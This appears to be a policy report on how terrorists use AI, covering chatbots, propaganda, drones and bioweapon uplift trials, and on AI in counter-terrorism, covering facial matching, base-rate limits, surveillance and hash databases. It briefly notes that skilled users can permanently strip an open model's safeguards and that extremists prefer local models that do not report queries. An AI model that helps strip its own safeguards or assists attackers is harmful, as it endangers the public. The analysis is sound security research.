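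Yeo proposes that governments ban AI agents from making unsolicited contact with people, and that platforms link each account to a real person. A ban would not deter a terrorist who already breaks more serious laws, so nearly all the benefit would have to come from the platforms' identity checks. Those checks would also make life harder for dissidents and others with good reasons to stay anonymous.

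### Planning, money and conventional weapons

In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT logs with violent fantasies and questions about explosives. The logs show that he wanted help, but not that the answers made him more dangerous. The logs also became evidence against him, a risk for anyone who plans an attack with a commercial chatbot.

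A month earlier, according to CREST, a pro-Islamic State account had released a video in which an AI-generated figure gave bomb-making instructions. Islamic State had long published do-it-yourself attack guides, but the AI presenter was new. Unlike a video or written guide, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and adapt its advice to the user, though it can also give wrong answers that an inexperienced user may not notice.

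Broekaert and Clarke searched the open channels of the Islamic State's main chat server in five languages. They found supporters asking chatbots about explosives and cyberattacks, and discussing whether AI could write software for armed drones. They saw many more ideas than results. But they could not see private chats, and the public never hears about many of the plots police stop, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence of how common such attempts are.

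The evidence that AI helps terrorist groups is weakest for financing. Terrorist groups still move funds through couriers and informal brokers, and some Islamic State branches use cryptocurrency. Broekaert and Clarke expect AI to help with fundraising appeals and petty cybercrime, but they cite no case of a group using it this way. This could change quickly, because ordinary criminals already use AI agents for cyberattacks.

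Terrorists' most plausible use of AI in conventional weapons is in drones. Two researchers cited by Broekaert and Clarke suggested in 2025 that al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel may already be using openly available AI models to modify its drones. Broekaert and Clarke think this needs more evidence. Analysts were discussing driverless car bombs as early as 2015, but none has been used.

### Slow adopters of a fast technology

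Sceptics argue that generative AI makes some terrorist work more efficient without changing the nature of the threat. Terrorists have quickly adopted new ways to communicate, from newspapers to live video, but they usually attack with whatever is cheap, reliable and close to hand. Warnings about new technology have often been wrong. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes, but Yeo notes that there is still no known terrorist cyberattack that caused physical destruction. Sceptics add that money and attention spent on imagined catastrophes cannot be used to prevent ordinary attacks.

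Broekaert and Clarke also expect terrorists to adopt AI slowly and selectively, though they take the worst cases more seriously. They describe four stages: clumsy experiments, gradual refinement, a breakthrough, and a contest with the security services. In the Islamic State, supporters usually try a technology first and the organisation approves it later.

AI has followed this pattern so far. An unofficial outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely in August 2023, but no official branch gave guidance until June 2025, when the Afghan branch declared in its magazine that using AI was a religious duty. The branch soon retracted that claim. Its guidance was mostly banal. For example, it suggested asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business.

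Slow adoption is less reassuring when the technology improves quickly. Twenty-two months passed between the unofficial advice and the official guidance. If METR's time horizons doubled every 131 days, the length of task that the best AI systems could complete grew more than thirtyfold over that period. A group that always adopts AI two years late still gets tools that improve as fast as everyone else's, and it doesn't have to invent them because AI companies do.

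The theory also predicts faster adoption as AI gets easier to use. Terrorists favour technology that is cheap, simple and available off the shelf. In 2023, AI was all three for making pictures and translating, but not for writing complicated software or running a large network of fake accounts. Capable agents let people with little skill do more of these jobs. Broekaert and Clarke consider it almost certain that more would-be attackers will ask chatbots for personal advice.

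Agents are much less able to supply practical skill. The Islamic State's car bombs became less effective towards the end of the Battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because many of its engineers had died. An AI system could preserve their written instructions, but not the judgement they had gained by building and testing. For most kinds of terrorism, AI seems more likely to help less able people attempt familiar attacks than to make new kinds possible.

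### How much AI helps a novice with biology

A lack of practical skill has also been a barrier to biological weapons. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological research in the 1990s and early 2000s without showing a serious operational capability. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argued that AI models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

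Tests of knowledge give some support to that view. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models had beaten its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. The models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in many ordinary experiments, from start to finish. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the institute cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) is mainly about the gap between such tests and an estimate of real risk.

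In a 2025 laboratory trial, the organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either AI models or only the internet. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for the steps of recreating a virus. Overall, the two groups' success rates did not differ significantly.

Some people concluded that written advice cannot replace hands-on experience. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested that explanation by reading the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do on a computer, and then do the work by hand. The original analysis counted participants as correct if the right materials were among those they requested, but many had requested several sets and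 then used the wrong ones.

| People in the AI group | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose the right method | not counted | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

In the original analysis, 12 of the 56 people who had chosen correctly succeeded (21 per cent), compared with 12 of 29 (41 per cent) in the reanalysis. Bad advice therefore explains some of the failures that people had attributed to poor manual skill.

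A rough calculation shows how much better advice might have helped. If a project has several stages, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each stage:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Raising the probability of passing one stage from p to 1 multiplies the overall probability of success by 1/p. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 29 made the right choices, so perfect advice could have roughly doubled the number of successes, from 12 to about 25. That assumes the people who chose wrongly were as skilled at the practical work as the others, which is probably too generous.

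Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the trial. The older models also coped much worse with badly worded questions, which novices tend to ask. The trial's overall result is therefore probably out of date.

Even so, 17 of the 29 people who made every choice correctly failed, and another 17 never requested materials. The task was only one part of the process, and the trial supplied a laboratory and materials that a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention. If a project had five stages and a novice had a 41 per cent chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five would be about 1 per cent. A group that could try again after each failure would do better.

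Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* against relying on would-be attackers' inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They are experienced laboratory scientists, but they work for SecureBio, which also took part in the reanalysis, so the two papers are not independent.

AI might help trained scientists more than novices, because trained scientists already have the practical skills. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the company flagged five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 and did not claim that the users intended harm. Medical research often involves the same work, so it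 is hard to tell which cases were dangerous. In October the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the biological threat but said the outcome he feared had not yet happened.

### Why design could outrun defence

A finished vaccine design is still a long way from a working defence. In August 2025, RAND researchers led by Casey Aveggio identified five asymmetries between biological attack and defence. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises them:

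| Asymmetry | Who benefits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attacker | A pathogen spreads by itself, while a vaccine needs testing, approval, manufacture and distribution |
| Cost | Attacker | Preparing for an outbreak costs billions of dollars, far more than making a pathogen |
| Range of threats | Attacker | An attacker needs one pathogen, while defenders face more than 1,500 known ones and possible new variants |
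| Tolerance for failure | Attacker | An attacker can try again after a failure, while one missed attack could be catastrophic |
| Access to tools and knowledge | Defender | Governments and companies have more money and equipment and can work openly |

AI most directly affects the first and last of these. Suppose a vaccine takes one month to design, six months to test and five months to manufacture and distribute. If AI makes the design instant, the total falls only from twelve months to eleven. AI may also shorten trials and improve factories, but people still have to take part in the trials and receive the doses. Meanwhile, AI could reduce defenders' one advantage by making expertise easier for attackers to get.

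A War on the Rocks article (2026) by an RNA biologist whose laboratory contributed to Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine warns that an attacker needs only weeks to create and release an engineered pathogen, whereas conventional vaccines and treatments can take years. The article is right that the attacker is faster, but "weeks" fits badly with the Active Site trial, where, given eight weeks, only 12 of the 77 novices with AI help completed the task that Rodriguez and colleagues examined. That estimate is more plausible for a state with its own laboratories.

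Defences that work against many pathogens avoid much of the delay, because nobody has to identify the disease before building them. Turner lists air and surface disinfection and rapid diagnostic tests among the options. A hospital or railway station that already has better air cleaning gets some protection from a new airborne virus from the first day. The difficulty is cost, because someone has to pay to install the equipment and maintain it for years in places that may never need it.

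The technology for a strong defence is now largely available, but nobody has yet combined it into a layered system, according to the report on an April 2026 workshop run by CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California (CGSR, 2026). Participants expected an attacker to act secretly, which makes it important to detect an outbreak quickly and work out who caused it, and AI could help with both.

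RAND's August 2026 strategy also uses layers of defense, with nine measures that aim to control dangerous information, keep materials from attackers, detect misuse and deter attacks, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, said that AI in biology is advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

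Different attackers call for different defences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a plan with nine layers of defence. It explains that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments must rely mostly on deterrence against a state programme. Deterrence works poorly against a terrorist who expects to die, so restricting access to materials matters most in that case.

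Guerra is more concerned about open biological data and tools from universities than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access. She proposes restricting the most dangerous datasets to legitimate scientists. This would slow some useful research and would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

### The time before open models catch up

Companies can restrict their own models. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Axios reports that Anthropic did not make its most capable model generally available for this kind of biological research. Such restrictions work only until someone releases an equally capable model with open weights.

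The developer of an open model cannot see how people use it, and a skilled user can permanently remove its safeguards. Some Islamic State supporters understand this. By April 2026, Broekaert and Clarke had found one telling others on the group's server that a model running on their own computer would not report their questions to the authorities. Open models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones, but they may still be good enough for a terrorist's purposes.

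Open models are about eight months behind the best American ones, by Fist and colleagues' estimate. Faster AI progress could make the delay shorter or longer, depending on who speeds up. If the gap now equals G months of progress at the old pace, and the best models reach a dangerous capability t months from now, open models reach it after a further

(G + (f − o) × t) / o months

where f is the pace of the best models and o is the pace of open ones. With a gap of eight months, this gives:

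| Pace of the best models | Pace of open models | Delay for a capability reached today | Delay for one reached in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 2 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 2 | 1 | 8 months | 20 months |

If everyone speeds up equally, defenders have half as long to prepare before open models catch up with the best ones. If the leading companies keep most of the benefit of automated research, that delay grows, but the dangerous capability also arrives sooner. At the old pace, the best models would reach it in two years and open models eight months later, 32 months from today. If only the best models improve twice as fast, they reach it in one year and open models still take 32 months, so defenders have the stronger model for 20 months before open models match it, instead of eight.

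The gap may be different in biology. Companies that test their models for dangerous biological skills before release could tell governments when a model first acquires one, so defenders would know when their time to prepare had begun.

Governments could complete only some preparations in four to eight months. A government that had already drafted the rules could fairly quickly require DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. EconoTimes reports that Britain's guidance on such checks, issued in October 2024, is still voluntary. Building vaccine factories and improving ventilation in public buildings takes years, so governments would have to start before any model crossed the threshold.

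## What AI adds to counter-terrorism

AI helps counter-terrorism most when investigators already know what they are looking for, such as a face, a name or a copy of a video. It helps much less with finding an unknown plotter among millions of people, because plotters are so rare that even a very accurate test flags mostly innocent people. Much stronger AI would make those flags easier to check, but it could not search messages that nobody had collected.

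Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian predict in a July 2026 CSIS brief, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, that AI will strengthen both extremists and states. They expect extremists to gain from many small improvements rather than new kinds of attack, and states from better surveillance and analysis. They see a precedent in the Provisional IRA's homemade bombs, which led Britain to develop ways of inspecting and disarming bombs remotely. The brief lists many ways governments can use AI but gives no measured results to show how well they work.

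### Collecting, translating and searching

The best-documented recent use of AI in counter-terrorism is Operation Shams II, which the international police organisation INTERPOL ran in Tunis in June 2026. INTERPOL's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026) reports that 28 officers and experts from 11 countries spent five days extracting 108,076 face images from material that jihadist groups had published. AI agents and AI-written scripts automated part of the collection and removed duplicates and poor-quality images. That left 6,362 faces, about 6 per cent of the total, for INTERPOL's facial recognition system. Trained officers checked the AI's output.

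By September, the operation had identified 126 suspected foreign terrorist fighters, with thousands of images still to process. Some of the leads were already in use in court cases, including one against two detained suspects.

AI mostly saved time here. At ten seconds per image, looking at every face once would have taken 300 hours, or more than a working day for each of the 28 people, and finding the duplicates by eye would have taken far longer. But the published figures leave out the proposed matches that officers rejected, so readers cannot tell from them how often the system was wrong.

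Byman and Subrahmanian report that AI systems can already transcribe a phone call, translate it and give it a threat score. This could greatly help an agency with too few linguists. For example, if a hypothetical agency records 10,000 hours of calls a week and has 100 linguists who can each listen to 30 hours, 70 per cent of the recordings are never heard. AI can transcribe all of them, so the linguists can spend their time on the passages that look important. A stronger system might also understand dialects and slang, or search years of old recordings in every language for a newly discovered address. It would still make mistakes, such as translating a joke so badly that it sounds like a threat.

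Better search tools also make each dataset more useful, which gives agencies a reason to collect more. British agencies were gathering large datasets about the general population long before current AI systems existed. When documents on these "bulk personal datasets" became public in 2016, the campaign group Privacy International said the agencies had admitted that most of the data concerned people who were neither a threat to national security nor suspected of a crime (The Intercept, 2016).

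Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, from November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies now appear to use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, and track and predict people's movements. The group had to infer much of this from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. It also found that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of the rules that apply to other users of data. Secrecy makes it harder for terrorists to evade the agencies' methods, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the agencies' claims of success or their critics' claims of harm.

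### Linking people and events

AI can help an investigator who has one suspect find out who else is involved by comparing travel records, payments, photographs and messages from many sources. The British defence think tank RUSI found that such methods can identify connections that human analysts would miss.

An INTERPOL case shows how a link can lead to an arrest. In 2024, Togo asked other countries for information about a man during an INTERPOL operation that used facial recognition to look for suspected terrorists in West Africa. Officers in Burkina Faso later arrested him during a border operation, according to INTERPOL's *West Africa border security operation targets Foreign Terrorist Fighters*. He was already known to have connections to terrorism, so the system helped police find an existing suspect rather than identify a new one.

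The most thorough public test of linking on a national scale had a discouraging result. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. An analyst could start from a number suspected of a link to terrorism, look up every number in contact with it, and then repeat the search twice more, each time starting from the numbers just found.

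Each of these steps, or "hops", greatly increases the number of people the search reaches. If everyone has 100 contacts and no contacts overlap, the first hop reaches 100 people, the second 10,000 and the third 1,000,000. Real contacts overlap, so the true numbers would be smaller. From 2012 a court allowed the agency to run these searches automatically on every approved number and store the results together.

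The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency with access to classified material, reviewed the programme after Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), its chairman told Congress that the board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

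The records provided extra leads on the contacts of known suspects and helped to show that some foreign plots had no American connection, but the leads largely duplicated the FBI's own work. The board found no deliberate abuse, but warned that the government might later use the records for other purposes and that people might avoid contact with journalists or campaign groups. It recommended ending the programme. Two of the five members disagreed with parts of the analysis and with two of the twelve recommendations. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

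This is strong evidence about one programme, but it doesn't show that AI would fail with richer data. The telephone programme had no recordings or messages to analyse, and a modern system could combine many kinds of records. But better analysis would not have solved the duplication. If police can get a suspect's records through an ordinary legal request, a database of everyone's records adds little except the ability to search for people nobody suspects yet.

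### Ranking leads when plotters are rare

Even an accurate test for unknown plotters can flag mostly innocent people, because plotters are so rare. Suppose that a country has 50 million adults, of whom 500 are planning terrorist attacks, and that a test flags 99 per cent of the plotters and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 495 plotters and about 50,000 innocent people, so only about 1 per cent of its flags would be right.

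In general, the share of flags that are right is

(s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the share of plotters that the test catches, f is the share of other people it wrongly flags, and b is the base rate, meaning how common plotters are in the population. Here b is 1 in 100,000. The result depends mostly on f:

| Share of innocent people flagged (f) | Plotters found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
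|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 495 | 50,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 495 | 5,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 495 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 495 | 50 | 91% |

Catching the last five plotters would barely change these percentages. For half of the people it flags to be plotters, the test has to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 100,000.

A much stronger AI system might achieve that, but an agency would struggle to prove it. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.001 per cent, the agency would have to run the test on about 300,000 people it knows to be innocent without a single false alarm. Measuring how many plotters the test catches is harder, because so few plotters are known and the next ones may behave differently. The 99 per cent in the example is therefore generous. Byman and Subrahmanian also stress that terrorism is rare and hard to predict from behaviour, and that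 a high score does not mean a person will commit violence.

The same test works far better on a smaller group with a higher share of plotters. Suppose investigators apply it to 5,000 people with close links to known terrorists, 50 of whom are plotting. It finds about 50 plotters and wrongly flags about five other people, so 91 per cent of its flags are right. This is a good reason to start from known suspects, but the search misses the other 450 plotters in the country, including any who act alone.

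Police also avoid much of the problem when they look for particular people instead of predicting behaviour. During a two-week INTERPOL operation around the Mediterranean in 2024, officers made more than 16 million checks against its databases and got 187 hits, about one for every 86,000 checks, according to Counter Terror Business. The operation, which INTERPOL (2024) calls Neptune VI, led to 66 arrests and identified 81 people subject to INTERPOL alerts. One of those arrested was wanted for an attack on a church in Pakistan 23 years earlier. In the 2025 operation, INTERPOL (2025) counted 328 people under such alerts, of whom 57 had suspected links to terrorism. These checks can produce very few false alarms because a name and passport number either match a record or do not, but they cannot find anyone whom no country has reported.

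A system that is almost useless for finding plotters could be very good at finding a government's critics, because critics can be far more common. If one million of the 50 million adults hold a certain political opinion, a test with the same error rates flags 990,000 of them and 49,000 other people, so about 95 per cent of its flags are correct.

Privacy International cites reports from early 2025 that the US government was using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts, with the aim of revoking the visas of those whom officials saw as supporters of Hamas. The effort was called "Catch and Revoke". Supporting a terrorist organisation is a much broader category than planning an attack, and software can easily confuse it with support for a political cause. Byman and Subrahmanian note that governments may demand less evidence against foreigners entering a country than they would in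 a criminal case against a citizen. A wrongly flagged student could lose a visa without proof of a crime.

### Investigating 50,000 leads

No security service could investigate 50,000 people properly by hand. At 20 hours per person, the work would take a million hours, which is a year's work for about 600 investigators. This is the main reason a test that is right 1 per cent of the time has been little use in practice.

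AI agents could change that. If an agent could investigate a lead for $20, investigating them all would cost only about $1 million. If these investigations kept 95 per cent of the plotters and 1 per cent of the innocent people on the list, it would shrink from about 50,500 people to about 970, of whom 470, or nearly half, would be plotters. Human investigators could reasonably look into everyone who remained.

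This would be a large improvement, but only if the second check uses new evidence. If the first system flagged an innocent man because he bought fertiliser and visited an extremist website, an agent that reads the same two records will probably make the same mistake. It needs other evidence, such as proof that he owns a farm and visited the website while helping his daughter research a school essay.

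Some of that evidence may not exist. Suppose that 200 of the 495 plotters on the list made their plans only in person. Agents would find nothing further against them or against most of the innocent people. The agency could clear everyone in both groups and miss the 200, or it could keep tens of thousands of innocent people under suspicion. More intelligent analysis would not remove this choice, because the two groups' records look the same. The agency would need to collect new evidence, perhaps by watching the suspects or recruiting someone who knows them.

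Agents can also make mistakes. OpenAI's research agents still fail at many short tasks, and an investigation is harder to check than a computer program. An agent might confuse two people with the same name or treat a rumour as fact. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateur investigators on the internet wrongly named a university student, Sunil Tripathi, as a suspect. According to Byman and Subrahmanian, the claim spread through social and traditional media and led people to attempt a crowdsourced manhunt. Thousands of agents working from the same bad source could repeat an error like this, and their agreement might look like confirmation. Officials may also trust a computer's conclusion too readily, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

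Investigations that need little human work would also remove an informal protection for privacy. When each one takes days of skilled work, an agency has to choose its targets carefully even if the law is permissive. Brian Leveson, who oversees Britain's surveillance powers as Investigatory Powers Commissioner, warned that AI could let investigations cover "far more individuals than was ever previously possible", Computer Weekly reports. In the example, even if every agent worked perfectly, agents would go through the private lives of about 50,000 innocent people to find fewer than 500 plotters.

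Software reading a message may invade privacy less than a person reading it, especially if the system deletes the data of everyone it clears. But someone the software wrongly flags may still face questioning or a travel ban, even if no person read the messages.

CETaS (2023), a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, proposed a structured way of judging whether such an intrusion is proportionate. An agency would consider the data it uses, the results, the amount of human inspection, the tool's design, how the agency manages the data, and the time and resources involved. The list is useful because it treats automated analysis as an intrusion separate from the decision to collect the data. But it does not establish how many innocent people an agency may acceptably investigate to stop one attack.

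In a later CETaS survey of 3,554 British adults, more people supported than opposed a national security agency processing personal data, even identifiable medical records, according to Computer Weekly. The public may therefore be fairly tolerant of such processing, but general support for an agency's work is weak evidence of how people would react to a system whose flags are wrong 99 times out of 100.

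### Disrupting plots and cutting off money

Investigators with good evidence still have to decide when to arrest a suspect. Waiting may give them enough evidence for a conviction, but the attack may happen first. AI can organise the evidence and alert investigators when a suspect buys something dangerous, but officers have to make the arrest and a court has to accept the case.

Public accounts mostly attribute recent successes to cooperation between people. In the first week of June 2026, the European police agency Europol brought investigators together to work on suspected members of the Islamic State's Afghan branch. They exchanged more than 100 gigabytes of information and traced travel routes through Europe, South America and the United States. Albanian Daily News' *Counter-terrorism Operation Disrupted Islamic State Khorasan Province Activities* reports that Europol's quick response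 to an urgent request for intelligence allowed the authorities to arrest several suspects. Security researchers quoted on the 2024 Paris Olympics in CTC at West Point's *From the Editors* also emphasise intelligence work and coordination between agencies.

Neither account credits AI, although police may have used it without saying so. AI should be good at sorting 100 gigabytes of files from many countries. A stronger system might find the important connection on the first day instead of the fifth, provided each country is willing to share its files.

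Authorities can find suspected terrorist funds but seize very little of them. During a two-month operation in Africa, they screened more than 15,000 people and organisations and found about $260 million with possible links to terrorism. They had seized about $600,000 of it, or 0.2 per cent, when INTERPOL announced the results. MCAC's *83 arrests in landmark African operation against terrorism financing*, a copy of that announcement, says investigators were still trying to trace and recover more. AI could follow payments through hundreds of accounts far faster than an accountant, but the authorities would still have to prove where the money came from and get a bank or a foreign court to cooperate to seize it.

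Byman and Subrahmanian also think AI can improve predictions of when and where a group will strike and what kind of target it will choose. This is a more promising use of prediction than scoring individuals, because mistakes do less harm. If a forecast wrongly sends extra guards to a railway station, the police waste some money, but nobody becomes a suspect. These forecasts need a long record of a group's attacks, so they are likely to work better for an insurgency than for someone who attacks only once.

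### Removing terrorist content

Technology companies find copies of known terrorist material by comparing digital fingerprints called hashes. When one company finds a video of an attack, it uses software to turn the video into a hash, which is a string of numbers, and adds the hash to a shared database. Other companies calculate hashes for the files on their own platforms and look for matches, so they don't have to exchange the video itself.

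To catch altered copies, companies use perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look similar. Suppose each hash has 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 places, while the hashes of a picture and a slightly smaller copy might differ in only five. A company that accepts up to 30 differences as a match will catch the copy. If it accepts more differences, it will catch copies that have been altered more heavily, but it will also wrongly flag more innocent pictures.

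The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit founded by technology companies, runs the main shared database. At the end of 2024, the database held about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, most of them images, according to GIFCT (2025). About 13 per cent of the hashes carried a label for a particular attack, and 31 per cent of those, or roughly 90,000, concerned the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand. Supporters of such attacks keep sharing new versions of the material to avoid detection.

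GIFCT also runs a system to alert its members when an attack has a significant online side. Members used it 14 times in 2025, twice as often as in 2024. The increase does not necessarily mean that twice as many attacks spread online, because GIFCT revised the system in 2025. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic, TikTok and Roblox among the seven companies that joined GIFCT that year.

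Altered media can defeat the matching. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) explains that cropping and editing make a copy harder to recognise. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that some changes are invisible to people but large enough to prevent a match, and that an attacker can also alter a harmless picture so that it matches a banned one. The danger may be smaller in practice. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found that three widely used methods held up well against attackers who could not see how the method worked, had a limited number of attempts and had to keep the picture recognisable.

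A more basic problem is that a hash database matches only material someone has already found, and generative AI can produce a new picture with the same message in seconds. The AI-generated image that spread after the Southport murders in 2024 would have matched nothing when it first appeared. To catch such material, a company needs AI that classifies posts by their meaning, which again raises the problem of rare events. If a platform receives a billion posts a day, of which 10,000 are terrorist propaganda, a system that wrongly flags one ordinary post in 10,000 will produce about 100,000 false alarms daily.

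A stronger system could reduce these errors by considering context. The same footage of an execution may be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another, and hash matching cannot distinguish the two. Most of GIFCT's labels require judgement. Among the hashes labelled by type of behaviour, 76 per cent are labelled as glorifying terrorism. This creates a risk to free speech, because a government or company with a broad idea of "glorification" could remove legitimate protest or reporting.

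The database has some protections against this. A match does not remove anything automatically, because each company decides what to do under its own rules. Companies can also record whether they agree with another member's label. Nearly all of this feedback was positive, but by the end of 2024 only about 2 per cent of the hashes had any. A working group that reviewed the system recommended ways to make it more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says the organisation planned to carry them out during 2025. AI could help by rechecking every item, as long as the companies still have the original files.

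### Limits that faster AI would leave in place

Rapid AI progress would not remove the base-rate problem, because plotters would still be rare. It could reduce false alarms, perhaps by a lot, and make the remaining ones easier to investigate. But agencies would still have few real cases to learn from, and some plotters would still look like everyone else until shortly before they attacked.

Legal limits are less secure because governments can change them. In June 2025 Statewatch and other campaign groups warned that a British data bill would give law enforcement broad exemptions from data protection rules and weaken people's right not to be subject to automated decisions. If AI makes mass surveillance cheaper and apparently more accurate, governments will have a stronger argument for loosening the rules, particularly after an attack.

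Byman and Subrahmanian recommend independent audits, transparent oversight and review by judges for AI systems used in counter-terrorism. They consider government misuse of AI in the name of counter-terrorism one of the greatest long-term dangers. Faster AI progress would make audits harder to keep up to date. If an audit takes six months and an agency changes its model every four, the auditors always report on a model the agency no longer uses. Auditors could instead measure results continuously, for example by counting the errors in a random sample of each month's flags. They would have more time if governments were slow to adopt new models.

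The US oversight board's 2014 proposals would also still be useful. Medine called for independent lawyers to argue against the government in important cases before the secret surveillance court, which normally heard only one side. The board also held that a government wanting to keep an intrusive power should have to prove that the power materially improves security. By that standard, an agency would have to show what an AI system found that ordinary investigation would have missed. None of the published results for AI in counter-terrorism, including INTERPOL's, contain that comparison.

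Terrorists will also adapt. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, has integrated AI into combat and its daily operations. A group that knows agencies can search every recorded call may use couriers, meet in person or run AI models on its own computers. But a group that avoids the internet finds it harder to recruit strangers, raise money and coordinate, so surveillance can weaken it even without an arrest.

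Human sources would therefore remain valuable, and might become more so. An AI agent can pose as a sympathiser in an online chat, but only a person can attend a meeting where everyone has left their phone at home. That person might be an informant, or a worried brother or friend who decides to call the police. Such people have to trust the police to treat them and their community fairly, which would be harder if a system wrongly flagged thousands of their neighbours.
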